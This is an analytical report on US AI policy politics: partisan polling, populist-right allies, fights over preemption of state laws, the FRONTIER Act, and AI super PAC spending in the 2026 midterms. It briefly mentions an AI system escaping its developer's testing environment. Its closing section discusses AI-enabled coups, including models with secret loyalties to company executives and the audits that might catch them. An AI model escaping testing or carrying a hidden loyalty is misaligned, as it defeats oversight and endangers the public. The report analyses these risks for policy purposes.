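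Officials' views on AI policy did divide by party. They rated their agreement with each proposal on a five-point scale. After adjustment for factors such as age, education and how the county had voted, Republicans scored about 0.7 points below Democrats on whether the government should regulate AI at all, and about 0.6 points below on rules to make sure that AI systems are safe, robust and fair. The party gaps on health and quality of life were only 0.3 to 0.4 points.

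Old disagreements account for some of this. The widest gaps were over a universal basic income (1.7 points) and higher corporate taxes (1.3 points), which the parties would dispute even without AI. Officials were much less divided over rules aimed at AI itself, and stricter data privacy, which 80 per cent supported, showed no significant party difference. A Republican official who doubts that government agencies do anything well can share all of a safety researcher's fears and still vote against the researcher's bill, without anyone having co-opted the cause.

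The share of Republican officials who thought the government should regulate AI also rose, from 43 per cent in 2022 to 68 per cent in 2023, while among Democrats it rose from 75 to 84 per cent. Hatz and colleagues caution that the difference between these increases could be due to chance, that officials who answered may differ from those who did not, and that the results may not apply to state or federal politicians. The second wave ended in June 2023, four months before Biden signed his executive order, so it records Republican officials' views before there was a Democratic policy on AI for their party to oppose.

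### Why the agreement may not last

AI matters little to most voters compared with other issues. In the September poll run by the data journalist G. Elliott Morris, 38 per cent of Americans named prices as the country's most important problem, and 59 per cent put prices among their top three (Morris 2026, *Poll*). The political scientist Kyle Saunders writes in *AIPolitics 18* (2026) that voters rank AI well below inflation, immigration, health care, abortion and crime. People tend to hold opinions loosely on subjects they rank low. Legislators can also ignore a majority that will not vote on the issue, which may be why 74 per cent support for an agency has not produced one.

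Most of the questions also describe a policy without naming a politician. Agreement weakens when a question names a leader or an institution, which is the closest these polls come to giving a party cue. Axios' *Exclusive new poll* (2023), conducted by Morning Consult, found that Americans across the political spectrum were more pessimistic than optimistic about AI, but that Democrats trusted Biden to handle it and Republicans trusted Trump. Trump's supporters were also much more likely than Biden's to say that AI would reduce their trust in election results, by 47 to 27 per cent. Much of that distrust probably dated from the 2020 election.

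An experiment that varied only the party named as backing a safeguard would give a clearer answer than any of these polls. The experiments on pandemic plans and on Trump's and Biden's positions suggest that the party label would change people's support. They can't show by how much, because AI is newer to voters than most of the policies in those studies, and a limit on presidential power is an unusual kind of policy.

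Saunders describes two ways party leaders could affect this agreement. In the first, leaders choose positions and voters follow, so leaders determine whether and how AI divides the parties. In the second, which he has defended for decades, voters already hold fairly consistent commitments and move to the party that matches them once its leaders make their positions clear. He thinks AI will sort voters in the second way. Neither party's leaders have taken a clear position yet, since each party has politicians and donors who want rapid development and others who distrust the industry. That would help explain why voters in both parties still give similar answers.

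Pew's figures fit the first account better. Conservatives already disliked regulation in 2023, when they were the group more worried about AI, and their principles can't have reversed in three years. Saunders could reply that the parties had not by then taken positions that voters could recognise, and that conservatives who favour free markets only later saw how their principles applied to AI. On either account, a presidential candidate who made AI a central issue in 2028 could widen the gap quickly.

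Trust in the regulator may be the least stable part of the agreement. In March 2025, two months into Trump's second term, 54 per cent of Republicans and 36 per cent of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively, according to Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (2025). For the European Union, the figures were almost exactly reversed. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) confirms that Republicans used to doubt the government's ability to regulate AI more than Democrats did. If these answers depend on who is president, each party's voters will see a safeguard that relies on a federal agency as safer when their own party holds the White House.

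## What have allies on the populist right achieved for AI safety?

The populist right, meaning Republican politicians and commentators who distrust large technology companies, has helped stop Congress from overriding state AI laws. This is its main achievement for AI safety so far. It has had much less success with new rules. Some of its members have sponsored AI bills with Democrats, but Congress has not passed any that regulate the most capable models.

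### Why populists distrust the AI industry

Woolf's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety* describes a rift within Trump's "Make America Great Again" movement between the tech right and nationalists. The tech right includes Elon Musk, Marc Andreessen, the investor Peter Thiel and Senator Ted Cruz. The nationalists include Steve Bannon, the broadcaster Tucker Carlson and Marjorie Taylor Greene, then a Republican congresswoman from Georgia. The two groups disagree over AI and other issues, including the visas that technology companies use to hire foreign engineers.

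Bannon talks mostly about jobs and favouritism. In Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, he calls the administration's alliance with technology companies "crony capitalism" and warns that a "technocratic elite" threatens the jobs of Trump's own voters. Senator Josh Hawley also worries about jobs, and he campaigns on the danger to children, an issue that matters a great deal to state politicians. Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator in Texas and a former school counsellor, told Woolf that she did not want companies to "beta-test on our kids".

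Some conservatives object on religious grounds. Brendan Steinhauser, whose non-profit, the Alliance for Secure AI, favours a cautious approach, traces evangelical unease to the belief that God gave humans a special place that nothing else should take. Joe Allen, who appears on Bannon's podcast, considers the attempt to build something greater than the human mind "blasphemous". But the Christian ministers who wrote to the White House in May 2025 wanted AI to keep accelerating "responsibly". Family groups tend to blame Trump's advisers. Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative research group, told Semafor that Trump's AI policy was unpopular because his adviser David Sacks represented the technology industry.

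Hardly any of these allies talk about a government using AI to keep itself in power. Bannon comes closest with his argument about a "technocratic elite". That argument would cover an AI executive who plotted a coup, but he doesn't apply it to presidents.

### The ten-year ban on state AI laws

In 2025 House Republicans tried to stop states from regulating AI for ten years by adding a provision to that year's main budget bill, the One Big Beautiful Bill. Overriding state laws with a federal rule is called preemption. The budget bill suited this purpose because it was exempt from the Senate's 60-vote requirement. Few people noticed the provision until the House had passed the bill. Marjorie Taylor Greene said she had voted for the bill without knowing about the provision and would otherwise have voted against it.

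Unions and left-wing Democrats opposed the ban, as their allies expected, but the Republican opposition surprised more people. Paxton wrote an open letter against the ban because it would have undone child protection measures that Texas had just passed. Sarah Huckabee Sanders, the governor of Arkansas and Trump's former press secretary, joined 16 other Republican governors in writing to congressional leaders. They praised the bill and Trump's "vision of American AI dominance", and objected only to losing their power to protect their citizens.

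With 53 senators, Republicans could lose three votes and still keep the ban, because an amendment to remove it would fail on a tie. Hawley, Rand Paul of Kentucky and Ron Johnson of Wisconsin opposed it. Cruz, who strongly backed the ban, then negotiated a compromise with Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee that shortened it to five years and exempted some laws. Bannon and others protested to Blackburn's office, and the deal collapsed. Blackburn and Maria Cantwell, a Democrat from Washington State, proposed removing the ban, and on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to do so.

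That margin makes the opposition look stronger than it was. Cruz voted to remove the provision himself. Many of the 99 had probably supported it and given up, since Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, a bipartisan advocacy group, told Woolf that senators had realised by then that it lacked the votes to survive. A few Republicans decided the outcome, because Democrats could not have removed the provision by themselves. Populists deserve much of the credit, but they share it with governors defending their own powers and with Paul, who is more of a libertarian.

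### Later attempts at preemption

Supporters of preemption kept trying. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) gives most of the dates in this table.

| Date | Attempt | What came of it |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | Cruz and Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, pushed for preemption in the annual defence bill | Congress rejected it |
| 11 December 2025 | Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws and withheld some broadband money from states with "onerous" ones | State laws remain unless a court or Congress overrides them |
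| 20 March 2026 | The White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard" | No law by December 2026 |
| 4 June 2026 | Members of both parties released a draft bill, the Great American AI Act, with a three-year freeze on state laws about AI development | Its authors split the draft into 11 bills |
| 23 July 2026 | Members of both parties introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would override state laws on catastrophic risk | Still in committee |

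Populists could help defeat preemption in Congress, but they could not stop the Trump administration from affecting state laws without a new statute. The Justice Department and Musk's company xAI sued over Colorado's 2024 AI law, and the state replaced the law before a court ruled. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, complains that the new version drops many safety and testing requirements, according to Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

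Having a Republican author did not protect a Utah safety bill from a Republican White House either. Doug Fiefia, a state representative and former Google employee, wrote a bill requiring the largest AI developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. It cleared a House committee without dissent. In February 2026 the White House wrote to the state Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable", and the bill died in the Senate. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) says the letter "helped stop" the bill, which seems fair, though other factors may have contributed. As with the Nebraska and Tennessee bills, officials can't have been reacting to a Democratic label.

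### Joint statements and bills

In October 2025 Bannon signed the Statement on Superintelligence, organised by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks. The statement calls for a ban on developing AI that far surpasses humans until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe and the public strongly supports it. Other signatories included the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck, Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice, and the AI scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. The list shows that fear of superintelligence is not confined to one party. But signing a statement commits a person to little, and the signatories did not have to agree on what a ban would look like in law.

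Hawley has gone further by sponsoring bills. In 2023 he and Richard Blumenthal proposed licences for AI companies. In September 2025 they introduced a bill that would require developers to submit advanced models to a testing programme at the Department of Energy, and a month later they introduced another to keep AI companions away from children. In November Hawley joined Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, on a bill that would require large companies and federal agencies to report how AI affects their workforce. The testing bill is closest to the concerns of safety researchers, while the other two 2025 bills follow populist priorities.

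The most detailed bipartisan safety bill came from other Republicans. Jay Obernolte of California introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026, with Lori Trahan of Massachusetts as its leading Democratic sponsor and two more members from each party. Obernolte has a master's degree in artificial intelligence and made his fortune in video games. He is close to Trump's movement, but he presents the bill as a way to protect innovation as well as the public. Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, gave a reason for the bill that a safety researcher might give. An AI system had just broken out of its developer's testing environment, and she did not want such incidents to "stay behind closed doors" (Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026).

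The bill covers models whose training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations. According to Rep. Lori Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), companies have more duties the larger they are:

- Every developer of such a model would publish a report on its capabilities and risks and tell the government about serious safety incidents.
- Developers with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and pay for an independent audit each year.
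- Developers with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would also face continuing review by a government-licensed outside body.

The commerce secretary could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one 90 days, though the secretary could renew a final order after a new finding. The company could ask for a hearing and, once an order was final, go to court.

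In exchange, states could not impose new duties on developers in the areas the bill covers. The June draft had gone further, and some people who wanted federal rules objected to it. The AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, opposed its freeze on state laws. In *Congress Should Do Something*, the legal scholar Bullock (2026) judged the draft the best federal framework yet for frontier safety but thought its preemption made it harmful overall. Fiefia was among 203 state lawmakers who signed a letter against the freeze.

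Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing in November and a floor vote in December (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). After winning the midterm elections, Democrats had less reason to accept his terms. On 19 November Trahan outlined a version that would let states keep stricter laws. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that she may go ahead without Obernolte, who has not agreed to the changes. Bills lapse if they don't pass before the new Congress convenes, so she would then have to reintroduce hers.

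Losing Obernolte would matter more in the Senate than in the House. By Lau and colleagues' count, Democrats will have 56 senators, four short of the 60 needed to end debate, and Trump could still veto a bill. A sponsor whom Trump has endorsed could help with both problems. But the new version should suit Republicans who fought for state laws in 2025 better than the original did. Trahan might replace one Republican who wants a single set of national rules with several who want states to keep their powers, but no senator has publicly offered that support.

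### Do conservative messengers persuade conservatives?

Advocates also hope that conservative allies will change voters' minds. Allen told Woolf that people look to politicians "for social proof", which is close to Zaller's account of elite cues. Allen thinks Trump presents technology executives as the good guys, while critics such as Blackburn and Greene tell the same voters to be suspicious. The best evidence on whether such messengers persuade voters comes from climate change.

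Benegal and Scruggs (2018), in *Correcting misinformation about climate change*, ran a survey experiment that varied who corrected false claims about the climate. Republicans speaking against their party's apparent interest were the most persuasive. They outperformed even scientists, whatever party the listener supported, according to UConn Today's *Republicans More Persuasive than Scientists on Climate Change*. This is likely because listeners trust speakers who have nothing to gain from their claims. Like other survey experiments, this one can't show whether the effect lasts.

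In *Tailored messaging increases understanding of climate change* (2021), Matthew Goldberg and colleagues tested conservative messengers in a field experiment. For a month they showed online videos to conservatives in Missouri's second and Georgia's seventh congressional districts, which have a solid mix of Republicans and Democrats. The speakers included Bob Inglis, a former Republican congressman; a retired air force general; and an evangelical climate scientist. The researchers showed the videos in only some postcode areas and aimed them at conservatives with middling views on climate change, who are easier to persuade. They surveyed 1,600 people before and after the campaign. Republicans' understanding of the dangers of climate change rose by "several percentage points".

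This is a useful gain for a month of advertising, but it doesn't show how much the messengers contributed. The researchers compared conservative speakers using conservative arguments with no campaign at all, so a neutral speaker with the same script might have done as well. According to The Journalist's Resource, they also warn that changing people's beliefs does not always change their behaviour or the policies they support. A senator would learn little from this result about whether primary voters will forgive a vote for regulation.

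*The limited effects of partisan and consensus messaging in correcting science misperceptions* (Chockalingam, Wu and colleagues, 2021) reports a survey experiment on COVID-19, climate change and vaccines. The experiment compared ordinary corrections with ones that cited a scientific consensus and were endorsed by a political party. Endorsement from a person's own party made a correction no more effective than an ordinary one, while endorsement from the other party made it less credible. If that is right, a Republican messenger on AI safety is valuable mainly because Republicans will not dismiss the message as Democratic. Partisan co-optation creates that risk of dismissal, so a Republican messenger could help even if they are not especially persuasive.

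This research is also hard to apply to AI. The Republicans in Benegal and Scruggs's experiment were credible because they were going against their own side, whereas Bannon gives up nothing by attacking technology companies on a podcast for people who already dislike them. A Republican who called for limits on how Trump may use AI would risk more and probably be more persuasive, but few are likely to do so. Benegal and Scruggs (2018) illustrate the risk with Inglis, who lost his House seat in a 2010 primary after calling for action on climate change.

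Supporting AI regulation does not seem to lose politicians elections yet. Four months after the White House attacked his AI bill, Fiefia beat a sitting Republican in the state Senate primary with 69.5 per cent of the vote. Utah voters may have had reasons unrelated to AI, but they did not reject him over the bill.

### Would they limit a president they support?

The populist right agrees with many Democrats about children, jobs and the power of companies. People who work on AI-enabled authoritarianism also need support for rules that would restrain a president, and these allies have a discouraging record on such rules. *This California Republican has a plan for controlling AI* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that Obernolte was one of seven California members of Congress who voted against certifying the 2020 election. Hawley was the first senator to say he would object to the results. Bannon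 told The Economist in October 2025 that Trump would get a third term, which the Constitution forbids, and that there was a plan for it. None of this involved AI, but it shows how they acted when a rule stood in Trump's way.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) has a similar gap. It defines catastrophic risk as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident, and excludes "lawful activity of the Federal Government". So it would not cover mass surveillance of political opponents, which might injure nobody and which officials could call lawful. It might cover a model with a secret loyalty, because the definition includes a model evading its user's control, but only if the harm met one of those thresholds.

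The bill would also give the commerce secretary, whom the president appoints, a new power to issue emergency orders restricting the use of a model by "particular persons or categories of persons". The secretary would have to give written reasons and inform Congress within three days. These are real checks, but a president who wanted to keep the best AI from his opponents might still find the power useful. The bill does little about abuse by the government because its sponsors wrote it to prevent accidents and weapons.

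Even on company power, the alliance weakened under Trump. Axios' *AI+ Government* (2025), a November newsletter, reported that the coalition of left and right against large technology companies had "fallen apart". Douglas Farrar, who had worked at the Federal Trade Commission under Biden, said the populists seemed to have lost their influence over Trump's policies. Brad Littlejohn of American Compass, a conservative populist think tank, said some White House officials shared his group's concerns, but the people Trump listened to on AI did not. Meanwhile, the companies had settled lawsuits with Trump and donated to his ballroom, and their executives had dined with him.

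Axios was writing mainly about antitrust enforcement, which the executive branch controls. Populists kept more influence in Congress, where they need only a few votes to block legislation. The same newsletter reported on the Hawley–Warner jobs bill, and within weeks Congress rejected preemption for the second time.

One of Axios's examples shows the limits of the alliance more clearly than the alliance's loss of influence does. In April 2025 Bannon praised Lina Khan, who had pursued technology companies as head of the Federal Trade Commission under Biden. By November Khan was helping Zohran Mamdani, a Democrat, prepare to become mayor of New York. Bannon called for the Department of Homeland Security to investigate whether Mamdani, a United States citizen born in Uganda, was in the country legally. Bannon was willing to work with Khan against companies, but also to turn a federal agency on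 an elected opponent, the kind of abuse that AI could make easier.

Some Republicans who opposed the ban on state laws would accept limits on a president. Paul has voted against Trump's use of emergency powers to impose tariffs, and the 17 governors were defending states as a check on Washington, whatever they thought of Trump. In their letter, the governors avoided breaking with the president by praising his aims and rejecting a single provision. That is harder to do when the provision at issue would limit the president himself. Some Republicans might accept a limit that took effect in January 2029, since they could not know which party would hold the White House by then, but it would not bind Trump during his term.

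## What did money for both parties buy in the 2026 midterms?

AI became a major subject of campaign spending for the first time in the midterms, the congressional elections of 3 November 2026. Leading the Future, an industry network, backed candidates of both parties who favour light regulation. Public First, whose largest funder is Anthropic, backed Democrats and Republicans who favour safeguards. Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together mostly attacked Republicans and wanted AI to be a Democratic issue. Every candidate these two groups attacked in the general election lost. Most of the Democrats Public First backed won, and most of the Republicans it backed lost. These results are weak evidence about any of the groups' strategies, including backing both parties, because Democrats did so well across the country.

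### Who paid

All these groups work through super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited money but cannot give it to candidates. They mostly buy advertising for or against candidates.

Leading the Future started in August 2025. Gage (2026), in *The AI factions*, lists its main donors as the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, who gave $25 million together. The donors want a single federal law on AI that overrides state laws. The network has one arm for Democrats, Think Big, and another for Republicans, American Mission. It copied Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, which rewarded friends in both parties in 2024 and punished opponents. The Los Angeles Times (2026), in *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates*, reported that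 Leading the Future's advertisements would discuss subjects such as the economy and immigration, even if they never mentioned AI.

By July 2026, Leading the Future had spent $9.3 million supporting Republicans and $7.2 million supporting Democrats, according to Citation Needed, a site run by the writer Molly White. It had also spent $8 million opposing Democrats and nothing opposing Republicans.

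Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman, and Chris Stewart, a former Republican one, founded Public First as a counterweight. It also has an arm for each party. Anthropic gave $40 million to its nonprofit, Public First Action, half of what the nonprofit had raised, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026). Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026) reports that Anthropic barred its money from going to elections. That condition probably matters less than it seems, because the gift can pay for the nonprofit's other work and free other donors' money for campaigns. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) found that the nonprofit had passed nearly $10 million to one of Public First's super PACs in a single reporting period.

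Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together have more openly Democratic roots. Two Democratic operatives founded Guardrails Alliance in June 2026, with money from technology workers and from unions of teachers and academics. Rob Flaherty, a co-founder of Tomorrow Together, worked on Kamala Harris's 2024 campaign.

Gage puts total spending by 6 November at $72.3 million, with $27.9 million from the industry side and $44.4 million from all the groups that favour safeguards. Her figures come from a tracker run by Transformer, a publication about AI and politics, which uses Federal Election Commission filings. Groups had until 3 December to report their last weeks of spending, so the final total may differ.

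Other counts are higher. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) cites White's total of $79 million across 68 seats. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports that Public First spent more than $63 million, by the group's own numbers, and Leading the Future at least $54 million. These figures probably include spending that federal candidate totals leave out, such as Leading the Future's $2 million of advertising for Byron Donalds, who was running for governor of Florida. Donalds later supported state AI regulation, which Leading the Future's funders oppose.

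### The Bores primary

Leading the Future chose its first target, Alex Bores, in November 2025. Bores, a Democratic member of the New York State Assembly, had co-written the RAISE Act, which requires developers of the most advanced AI to publish information about their safety protocols. He was running for Congress in a Manhattan seat so Democratic that the party's primary would effectively decide the race. According to Semafor, he was not close to being the front-runner, and becoming the industry's first target helped his campaign.

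Sledge counted $50.7 million of spending by Leading the Future and Public First in primaries across the country. They spent $21.3 million of that on this race, about $8 million against Bores and about $13 million for him. On 23 June Bores lost to Micah Lasher, a fellow Assembly member. With 85 per cent of votes counted, Lasher had 39.1 per cent and Bores 35 per cent, according to the newsletter HR NEWS (2026).

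The industry could claim a win, but it's hard to tell how much its money affected the result. Lasher had the support of the governor and the retiring congressman, and a super PAC with money from the former mayor Michael Bloomberg spent $10 million on him. He had also campaigned on AI safety, so the candidate Leading the Future helped to defeat lost to someone with a similar position. Public First spent heavily on a race in which both leading candidates broadly agreed with it.

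Leading the Future also lost donors because of the attack. OpenAI employees objected, and Brockman dropped a second planned gift of $25 million. Ron Conway, the group's only named Democratic funder, said in October that he would not give again. Both networks then spent much less. Sledge found that only 5 per cent of their direct spending went to contested general-election races.

### The results in November

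Gage and NDTV Profit reported these results within days of the vote, when a few races were still too close to call.

| Group | Whom it backed or attacked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Backed both parties | 41 of 48 candidates won, many in safe seats. Its three competitive general-election bets, all Republicans, lost |
| Public First | Backed both parties | 10 of 17 candidates won, mostly Democrats |
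| Tomorrow Together | Attacked six Republicans | All six lost |
| Guardrails Alliance | Attacked four Republicans and one Democrat | All five lost |

Winning candidates backed by Public First included Manny Rutinel of Colorado and Scott Wiener of California, who had both written state AI laws. Four Republicans it backed lost, in Texas, Alabama and Florida, while another, Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska, won. The Arizona Capitol Times (2026) reported that the nonprofit announced $15 million in July to help a dozen Republican members of Congress. By 26 October the whole network had spent only $1.1 million directly on general-election races, so those Republicans may have had little help in the general election.

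In the general election, Leading the Future spent the most on Senator Darline Graham of South Carolina, a state Trump had won by 18 points. Two of its super PACs spent $4.8 million supporting her, according to Stan, but she lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline".

The attack groups' eleven targets were ten people, because both groups opposed Senator Jon Husted of Ohio. The only Democrat was Jimmy Gomez, a California congressman. Leading the Future's Democratic arm had endorsed him but spent no money on him, according to The New Republic's *Dems Want to Regulate AI. But Will AI Money Divide Them?* Guardrails Alliance was thus willing to oppose a Democrat to make industry support look harmful, which a purely partisan group would probably not have done.

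One Florida race suggests that party mattered more than AI money. Jared Moskowitz, a Democrat whom Leading the Future had supported in his primary, beat Scott Singer, a Republican whom Public First backed. If the AI issue had decided the race, Singer should have had the advantage.

### Why this is not a clean test

Democrats flipped more than 40 House seats, and nine of the ten people the attack groups opposed were Republicans. The Straits Times' *US midterms* points out that the president's party usually loses seats in midterms, and that voters were angry about the cost of living and the war in Iran. Much larger spenders did no better. The Senate Leadership Fund, a Republican super PAC, spent more than $558 million and lost its five main races.

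A perfect record is also less surprising than it sounds. If each of the ten had an 80 per cent chance of losing even without being attacked, and their results were independent, all ten would lose about 11 per cent of the time. With a 90 per cent chance each, that rises to about 35 per cent. The true likelihood would be higher in both cases, because a national swing pulls down candidates of the same party together.

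The groups also chose their races, so a high win rate can be weak evidence of what their money achieved. By July, 25 of the 28 candidates Leading the Future had backed had won their primaries, according to a news report on Rep. Lieu's office website. Transformer's *What the first AI elections tell us* reports that two of Leading the Future's candidates in Texas won easily enough to avoid a run-off, after the network had spent about $1.26 million on them. Similarly, attack groups can pick opponents who are already in trouble.

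A fair comparison would measure each result against the one expected without the spending. In an invented example, a Republican won by 6 points in 2024, and Republican margins in similar districts where no AI group spent money fell by 10 points in 2026, so he would have been expected to lose by 4. If he lost by 5 after a month of attack ads, the ads may have reduced his margin by one point, which is less than the ordinary variation between districts.

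The similar districts would need to match on the previous result, whether the incumbent was running, what other groups spent, and whether anyone planned a data centre nearby. Researchers could learn more if a group randomly chose which areas saw its advertising, as Goldberg and colleagues' climate campaign nearly did. To judge Public First's approach, they should compare the Republicans it supported with similar Republicans it didn't, because comparing them with the Democrats it supported mainly measures the swing between the parties.

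### What voters said about AI

In NBC's exit poll, 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres "crucial" or "a major factor" in their vote, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*. Two-thirds said AI would do society more harm than good. These answers don't necessarily contradict earlier polls in which voters ranked AI well below prices, because a voter can call several things a major factor, and more people usually say a subject matters when a pollster names it. The question also combined AI with data centres, which people may oppose because of their electricity bills without having a view on AI safety.

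The local ballot measures are firmer evidence. Gage reports that voters went against data centres in 40 of 41 measures across ten states, with the industry's only win in Harwood, North Dakota. The Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026) adds that 21 of the successful measures were in Ohio, and that they ranged from bans to zoning rules. Cato opposes most technology regulation, but it is right that the results were not a national vote for one policy.

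Still, people can vote on a policy in a local measure without choosing a candidate from either party. A Republican could vote against a data centre and for a Republican senator on the same day. Comparing the two votes precinct by precinct would show how many did, and would be better evidence of agreement between the parties than the record of any super PAC. The comparison would not show whether those voters want safety tests for AI models or limits on how officials use them.

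### The case for letting Democrats own the issue

Some Democratic strategists think their party should now claim AI as an issue. "At the beginning of the cycle, this was a jump ball," Flaherty told Riccardi, in *Democratic political group launches new push to shape AI agenda before 2028*. He thinks Trump's opposition to regulation has since given Democrats the lead. Tomorrow Together, which spent $6.5 million on the midterms, is spending another $1.1 million to research how to talk to voters about AI. The party had already changed its message. ynet's *תבוסה לענקיות ה-AI* (2026), an Israeli account of a Politico investigation, reports that no Democratic campaign advertisement mentioned data centres between 2020 and 2024, but 659 did in this cycle.

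Money for both parties buys attention from people with power. *Democrats Warned Not to Upset Multi-Million Dollar AI Lobbyists* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that Democratic strategists advised candidates during the campaign not to antagonise groups with so much money. But after the vote, Alex Jacquez, a former Biden adviser, told NDTV Profit that members of Congress would be "much more frightened" of voters than of pro-AI spending. From January, Democrats can hold hearings and issue subpoenas without Republican votes. That is valuable for people who study AI-enabled authoritarianism, because a committee can ask how agencies use AI even if no bill on the subject could pass.

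But passing a law would still take several Republican senators, who could be harder to find if the issue becomes more closely associated with one party. Hundreds of advertisements from one party resemble an early stage of the climate dispute, when voters heard about the subject mostly from Democrats. Public First's losses also mean that fewer Republicans who favour safeguards will reach Congress. Jesse Hunt, the spokesman for Leading the Future, told advocates that regulation needs "60 votes in the Senate". He is right, although his funders benefit from deadlock.

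Republicans might instead compete for the issue. Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida has distanced himself from Trump's position. Republican lobbyist Greta Joynes said the message about beating China "did not resonate at all" where it needed to (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026, *Dems made Big Tech a foil*). Conservative researcher Daniel Cochrane blamed the defeat on his party's alliance with large technology companies (McHugh, Sutton and colleagues, *Big Tech goes down with GOP*). If enough Republican politicians agree, the defeat could bring the parties closer on AI, but they have less reason to change if they blame the war and prices.

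### Narrow money and the reply to it

Leicht warned in *The Flood* in the summer that money for AI safety could damage the cause if it flowed "too narrowly and visibly". When a few organisations hold most of the money, he argues, opponents can easily describe them as one faction and raise funds against it. Each race they enter becomes a fight about AI, and cautious politicians say nothing. His example is the Bores race, where supporters of safeguards spent about $19 million and the expected winner still won.

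Leicht also objects to how advocates treated Lori Trahan, the Democrat who helped draft the Great American AI Act. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group connected to Public First, ran advertisements against her because the draft would have overridden some state laws. Leicht liked the draft and says the group ignored the safety provisions in it. He fears that politicians who care about safety but disagree with advocates on other subjects will learn to keep quiet. He wants many separate groups, including ones that appeal to national security conservatives and to pro-technology Democrats, so that each politician can support safeguards for reasons their own voters accept.

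Advocates of a single strategy reply that Democrats will be the ones to regulate technology, and that no Democrat can build a majority against unions, child safety groups and public opinion. They therefore think that spreading money across weak organisations wastes it. Leicht takes the argument seriously but thinks it overrates the effect of extra money. He says money can help a politician find a message and a reason to care, but once they have both, more money mostly goes into expensive contests and rarely decides them.

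The midterms support part of each argument. Leicht feared that many politicians would stay silent, but Democrats did not, and public anger seems to have done more than advertising to change their minds. He was right, though, that concentrated money would attract suspicion. White, quoted in Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026), said the contest "really mirrors the corporate competition" between OpenAI and Anthropic. The day after the election, McHugh and colleagues reported that David Sacks was still worried about regulatory capture by the leading AI companies. Public First's bipartisan structure gave it little protection from that charge because the same company was the largest donor behind both its Republican and Democratic arms.

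The campaign also barely addressed whether Democrats would vote for a rule on what a president may order AI systems to do. They ran against data centres and technology billionaires, which carries little political risk for a party while the other side holds the White House. Winning on data centres doesn't show that the party would vote for such a rule, which would also bind the next Democratic president.

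## Whom should a warning about AI power grabs name?

Anyone who warns about a power grab has to say which person, office, company or state is likely to seize or abuse power. The choice affects which political party will listen and which safeguards seem sensible, and a safeguard against one actor often strengthens another. It is probably best in most cases to name an office and the power its holder could abuse, such as "any president who can give orders directly to armed robots". This accuses nobody in particular but still describes something that a law or contract could change.

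Forethought thinks the people most likely to stage an AI-enabled coup are military officials, heads of state, and the leaders of frontier AI projects, which build the most capable systems. It chose them for their positions and makes no claim about how many of them would want to seize power. In the scenarios it finds most plausible, the person starts out with much smaller aims. Foreign governments are not on the list, although many AI policy groups talk about China.

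| Threat actor | Likely route to power | Who may hear an attack on their side | Safeguards that follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company leaders | Secret loyalties in systems they sell to the government | The party closer to the company | Audits, government oversight |
| Head of government | Soldiers and civil servants replaced by AI that obeys one person | The president's party | AI that follows the law, limits on who can command it |
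| Military officers | A few units of robots under one commander | Probably neither party | Several people to approve each major order |
| Foreign state | Spies who tamper with American systems | Neither party | Tighter security, often a faster national programme |
| An office, with no name | Any power that comes with the office | Whoever holds it, if listeners fill in the name | Rules that bind every holder |

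The third column is an inference from how the parties behaved in 2025 and 2026, not the result of an experiment.

### Company leaders

Tom Davidson told AXRP that he knew of no weapons manufacturer that had used its own products to stage a coup. He said this was because manufacturers need soldiers to use the weapons, and the army has trained those soldiers to respect the law, and because governments buy from several manufacturers, which would all have to conspire. AI could remove both obstacles if robots replaced soldiers and one or two companies supplied the software for all the robots.

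A chief executive would still have to work in secret, which Davidson thinks is the main difficulty. Someone might keep a copy of a model and discover its hidden loyalty five years later with a better test. Military drones would also probably run on specialised software. The company's general model would then have to design hundreds of different systems that all stayed under the company's control, while military engineers checked the designs.

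The safeguards against this are mostly technical. Forethought recommends independent audits for secret loyalties and security strong enough to stop a company's most senior executives from tampering with its models. It also suggests that a company's AI should refuse to help executives escape board oversight.

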